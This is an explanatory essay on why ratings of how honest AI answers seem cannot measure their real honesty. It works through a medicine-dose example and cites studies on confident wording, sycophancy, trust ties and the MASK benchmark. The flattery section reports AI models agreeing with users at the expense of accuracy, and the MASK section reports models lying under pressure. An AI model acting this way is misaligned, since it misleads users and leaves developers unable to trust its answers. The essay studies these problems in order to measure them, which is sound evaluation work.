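To test whether the ratings reflect real benefit, the developer can randomly assign some users to each version and give them all the same task. The developer might then measure the time they take, the number of errors they make or, for a tutoring system, their score on a later test without AI. If the version with higher ratings also produces better results on several tasks, the developer can rely on ratings for similar tasks and repeat the trial occasionally.

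One overall number is enough when the developer only needs to know which answers a particular group of users will prefer, the raters come from that group, and a bad answer would only disappoint them. For example, a developer choosing between two versions of a tool that suggests names for pets only needs to ask which suggestions people like better.

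## Judging honesty

A user can tell at once whether a suggested pet name is appealing, but may never learn that a confident answer about a medicine was wrong. A developer who wants ratings of honesty has to keep three properties apart:

- **Truth:** the statement matches the facts.
- **Honesty:** the model asserts what it otherwise represents as true, for example when someone asks the same question neutrally.
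- **Seeming honest:** the reader has the impression that the answer is honest.

Suppose the correct dose of a medicine is 100 mg. Truth and honesty can then combine in four ways:

| Dose the model gives when asked neutrally | Dose it gives this user | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 100 mg | Yes | Yes |
| 100 mg | 500 mg | No | No |
| 500 mg | 500 mg | No | Yes |
| 500 mg | 100 mg | Yes | No |

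An honest mistake and a lie can have the same wording, in which case no reader can tell them apart from the text alone. Magnitude estimation measures only how honest an answer seems to the rater, so it is useful as a measure of truth or honesty only if that impression closely matches how true or honest the answer is.

### Why no exponent can recover honesty from the ratings

Under fixed viewing conditions, brightness depends only on luminance, through a curve *f* that always rises:

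*B* = *f*(*L*).

Each brightness corresponds to exactly one luminance, so anyone who knows the curve can work out a light's luminance from how bright it looks. Without knowing the curve, they can still infer that the brighter-looking of two lights has the higher luminance.

How honest an answer seems may also depend on how confident it sounds:

*I* = *g*(*H*, *W*),

where *I* is the impression of honesty, *H* is the answer's actual honesty and *W* is the confidence of its wording. If *g* rises with both, a less honest answer in confident words can make the same impression as a more honest one in cautious words. A formula that turned *I* back into *H* would have to give two results for the same input, which no formula can do.

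In this invented example, *H* is the percentage of an answer's claims that agree with the model's answers to neutrally worded questions, and the impression is *H* multiplied by *W*.

| Answer | Honesty (*H*) | Wording (*W*) | Impression (*I*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.8 (cautious) | 72 |
| B | 60 | 1.2 (confident) | 72 |
| C | 70 | 1.2 (confident) | 84 |

If a rater reports *N* = *c* · *I*ᵐ, answers A and B get the same number whatever *c* and *m* are. Answer C gets a higher number than A for every positive *m*, although it is less honest. Adding more raters doesn't correct this, because confident wording affects them all in the same direction. Correcting it requires knowing *W*. Dividing each impression by its *W* recovers the original values of 90, 60 and 70.

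### How far a developer can hold the wording fixed

Brightness has this problem too, since a grey patch looks lighter on a black bar than on a white one. But an experimenter can measure the bars with the same meter as the patch and keep them identical in every trial, so that brightness depends only on the patch's luminance. A developer would have to control wording in the same way.

This is necessary because systems probably don't all sound equally confident. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models matched answers to the ages of the people who wrote them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence ranged from 62 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within each model, the correlation between confidence and correctness was weak, between −0.27 and 0.12, so a confidence rating was a better indication of which model gave it than of whether the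 answer was right.

One way to control the wording is to swap individual words. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) made hedged versions of texts with words such as "may" and "possibly", and confident versions with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". The researchers assigned the tone at random, regardless of whether a text contained an error, and checked that the swaps hadn't changed other properties, such as length.

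Freer rewriting is riskier because it can change the substance. For *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), people compared 320 research ideas with restyled versions and judged that the scientific substance was the same in 93.1 percent of the pairs and different in the other 22 or so. Language models can also make a claim more or less certain when they rewrite it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this problem, and in its experiment people saw two versions of a scientific finding and chose the one that sounded more confident. A developer could use the same task to check that rewritten answers sound equally confident.

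Statistical adjustment is a weaker option. *WorldPM* (2025) adjusts for length and formatting when it predicts human preferences, but not for confidence. Adjustment also requires answers in which style and substance vary separately. In Yang and colleagues' original legal comparisons, the longer output was also meant to be the better one 99.3 percent of the time, so those data couldn't show whether the lawyers were rewarding length or quality.

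Even with perfect control, judging honesty would differ from judging brightness, because a hedge is part of the claim, while the bars are not part of the grey patch. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites the linguist Bruce Fraser's account of hedges as a way for speakers to show how far they commit themselves to a statement. "This drug may cause headaches" and "This drug causes headaches" are different claims, and a model that presents a guess as a certainty has misled the user. If a developer rewrites every answer in the same neutral tone, raters can no longer notice this, so their ratings measure how well they detect falsehoods, but not how honest the original answers were.

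### What confident wording does to raters

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to vary the confidence of AI answers. They told models to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", or assertively and persuasively, or gave no instruction about tone. Crowd workers, who could look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked a smaller set themselves.

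| Tone the model was given | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As one column rises, the other falls, as with answers A and C above. The crowd workers' rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones.

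The researchers' own order is less certain. Their percentages correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and 24 percent of them were refusals, compared with 3.5 percent of answers given without an instruction about tone. The table excludes refusals.

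The models in that study are long out of date, but a much larger experiment from 2025 found the same kind of confusion. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, usually a label or a percentage, and sometimes a sentence in the answer itself.

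Participants who saw such a sign rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and wrong answers 3.62. The averages for answers marked as high and low confidence were also 3.77 and 3.62. The two effects did not interact significantly. If they add up, a wrong answer with high confidence and a right answer with low confidence both score about 3.7, like answers A and B. Both effects were small. Participants only looked at a screenshot and had nothing to lose, so people who depend on an answer may look more closely.

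An AI's expressed confidence helps people when it matches the AI's accuracy. In one experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers placed hedges only where the AI was wrong. People then accepted 34 percent of those wrong statements, compared with 59 percent without hedges. When the researchers placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, some landed on correct statements, and acceptance of these fell from 87 to 49 percent. The overall effects of the AI's own hedges weren't statistically significant, so the second result is tentative. Still, people seem less likely to accept a hedged statement, whether or not it is correct.

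### What flattery does to raters

Agreement with the user can have a similar effect. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) warned that training on human feedback can favour answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people respond to sycophantic AI in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a conflict in which most people had judged the user to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took the user's side or didn't. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic AI more.

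*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

| Instructions | Correct answers after pressure | Result in the discussions |
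|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction; trusted less than the version with no special instructions |
| None | 59.6% | No significant difference from the two agreeable versions |
| Be agreeable, but allow gentle criticism | 44.7% | No significant difference from the version with no special instructions |
| Agree, even at the expense of accuracy | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version with no special instructions |

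This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the discussions were about matters of opinion and the participants never saw the test. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so bluntness may explain the low ratings. But a developer with only the trust ratings would not have known that one version gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested answers that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose from the critical answers to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell for the two most flattering levels. A rating alone therefore can't show how flattering an answer is, because an answer that is too harsh and one that is too flattering can get the same score.

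People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the ratings of high- and low-sycophancy chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most of the 24 participants noticed no difference between two such chatbots when nobody had told them what to look for. A developer can therefore have a separate group rate flattery and confidence, to find out whether the version that seems most honest is also the most flattering. These ratings are impressions too, so they can give grounds for suspicion but can't serve as the meter reading for *W*.

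### Why most comparisons of trust end in a tie

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people from the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models, and picked the better model or a tie on five questions. Ties made up 65 percent of the comparisons on "trust, ethics and safety", but only 10 percent on the overall winner.

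Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that people find these qualities hard to judge in an ordinary chat. They favour a version of the second explanation, that conversations on a topic the user chooses rarely reveal differences in trustworthiness.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that models are equally honest. Models differed widely on the MASK benchmark, which tests whether they lie under pressure, though it covered a different set of models. Such differences may never appear in a friendly chat about cooking, where a model has no reason to lie. Factual accuracy must often have mattered in the HUMAINE conversations, because about 72 percent were requests for information and health was the most common subject. But people who ask because they don't know the answer can't easily judge which model got it right.

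The question may also have produced ties because it covered reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety together. A participant who found one model more transparent and the other safer had no better option than a tie.

The 10 percent for the overall winner doesn't prove that people judge overall quality well, because a small preference for one style is enough to pick a winner. The ties may be the more careful answers.

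A developer can test these explanations by planting a false statement in one of two otherwise identical answers. If most raters still choose a tie, they can't detect the falsehood. If they choose the true answer, ordinary conversations probably contain too few differences for them to judge.

### Whether honesty comes in degrees

People often call one answer more honest than another, but they can mean at least three things by it:

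- **The number of falsehoods** is a count. It has a true zero, and four falsehoods are twice as many as two.
- **Their gravity** is also an amount, but nobody can count it.
- **Intent** is closer to yes or no. The model either contradicts what it otherwise represents as true or it doesn't. There are borderline cases, such as a model that gives an answer in six neutral trials out of ten and then presents it as certain.

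A single rating of honesty mixes all three. Suppose one answer contains four innocent mistakes and another contains one deliberate lie. A rater who counts falsehoods will call the first answer less honest, while one who cares about intent will choose the second, though they may have no way of knowing the intent.

Honesty has a ceiling, as grammaticality does. Raters could judge dishonesty instead, but they would still need to know which statements were false and which were lies.

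### Checking the claims one by one

A developer can measure truth by having fact-checkers split each answer into claims and mark each one true, false or impossible to check. The measured share of false claims can then be compared with ratings of accuracy, though it has the weaknesses of other error counts.

Fact-checkers miss many errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent with their source texts and found inconsistencies in 128. A language model proposed possible errors, and people decided which were real. When two people checked the same 150 examples, they agreed 88 percent of the time.

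Agreement is much lower when annotators have to find the errors themselves. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries, and the overlap between their marks was at most 0.34, where 1 means identical. Giving annotators a list of claims to check therefore seems safer than asking them to highlight whatever looks wrong.

Checking claims can establish that the 500 mg dose was wrong, but not whether the model was honest, which depends on whether it otherwise represented 100 mg as correct.

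### Asking the model again without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says without it. They treat a consistent answer to neutral questions as the model's belief, without settling whether a language model believes things as people do. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has four steps:

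1. A prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement.
2. The researchers ask about the same fact neutrally three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, they add two related questions.
3. Another language model works out which version of the fact each answer supports.
4. A program compares the results. If the statement under pressure contradicts a consistent belief, it counts as a lie. Comparing the belief with the true figure gives a separate score for accuracy.

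The prompts include requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods and stand by an earlier false statement, according to the summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

The share of examples in which a model lied ran from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. These models are old now, but measuring honesty separately from accuracy is still useful. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Part of the correlation with honesty may come from how the test counts lies. Smaller models more often gave inconsistent answers to the neutral questions, and the test can't count a statement as a lie without a consistent belief to compare it with.

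The scoring also doesn't penalize evasion. A model that dodged every question would never lie and would get a perfect honesty score, so a developer should report evasive answers separately. The test doesn't measure lies of omission either, and the researchers assume an intent to mislead because of how they wrote the prompts. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4 percent of the time. That is good enough to distinguish 27 percent from 63 percent, but differences of a few points mean little.

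Despite these faults, the percentage of lies doesn't depend on how honest an answer sounds, so a developer can compare it with ratings of how honest the same answers seem. If the ratings don't fall as the percentage rises, the developer knows not to use them to measure honesty.

### Rating the gravity of known falsehoods

Ratings become more useful once raters know what is false, because they don't have to guess it from the wording. Before Warren and colleagues revealed whether an answer was right, trust in right and wrong answers differed by only 0.08 standard deviations. Afterwards it differed by 1.9, and the kind of confidence or source cue no longer had a detectable effect.

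They can then judge how serious each falsehood is, much as the Canadian respondents judged the seriousness of crimes. In *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in AI answers, annotators mark each error as high, medium or low in criticality, and the dataset keeps only errors that all the human validators confirm. With magnitude estimation, annotators could also say how much worse one error is than another. Seriousness suits the method because it has a natural zero and a wide range.

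The developer should show raters the false claim and the correction instead of the whole answer, so that its style can't affect them. With Warren and colleagues' examples, the instructions could read:

> A chatbot told a student that a block accelerates at 8 metres per second squared. The correct figure is 2. The seriousness of this error is 100. Give each error below a number that shows how serious it is compared with this one. If an error seems half as serious, write 50.
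>
> 1. The chatbot said to water a snake plant every day. The soil should dry out between waterings.
> 2. The chatbot said that the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug is 500 mg twice a day. The correct dose is 100 mg twice a day.

Patients or gardeners may not know the likely consequences of such errors, so experts should rate the errors or describe the consequences in a sentence. If a test like MASK has shown that a statement was a lie, the developer can tell half of the raters and see how much intent adds to the statement's rated gravity.

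Gravity ratings can change which version looks better. Suppose fact-checkers find four errors in one version's answers, each rated 20 for gravity, and a single error rated 400 in another's. The second version has fewer errors, but its total gravity is higher, at 400 compared with 80. Even if raters exaggerate, the single error still outweighs the other four together unless *m* is above about 2.2.

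Ratings of how honest an answer seems are also useful. Among statements that fact-checkers have found false, those that seemed most honest to uninformed raters are the most likely to deceive users, and the developer should fix the most serious of these first.
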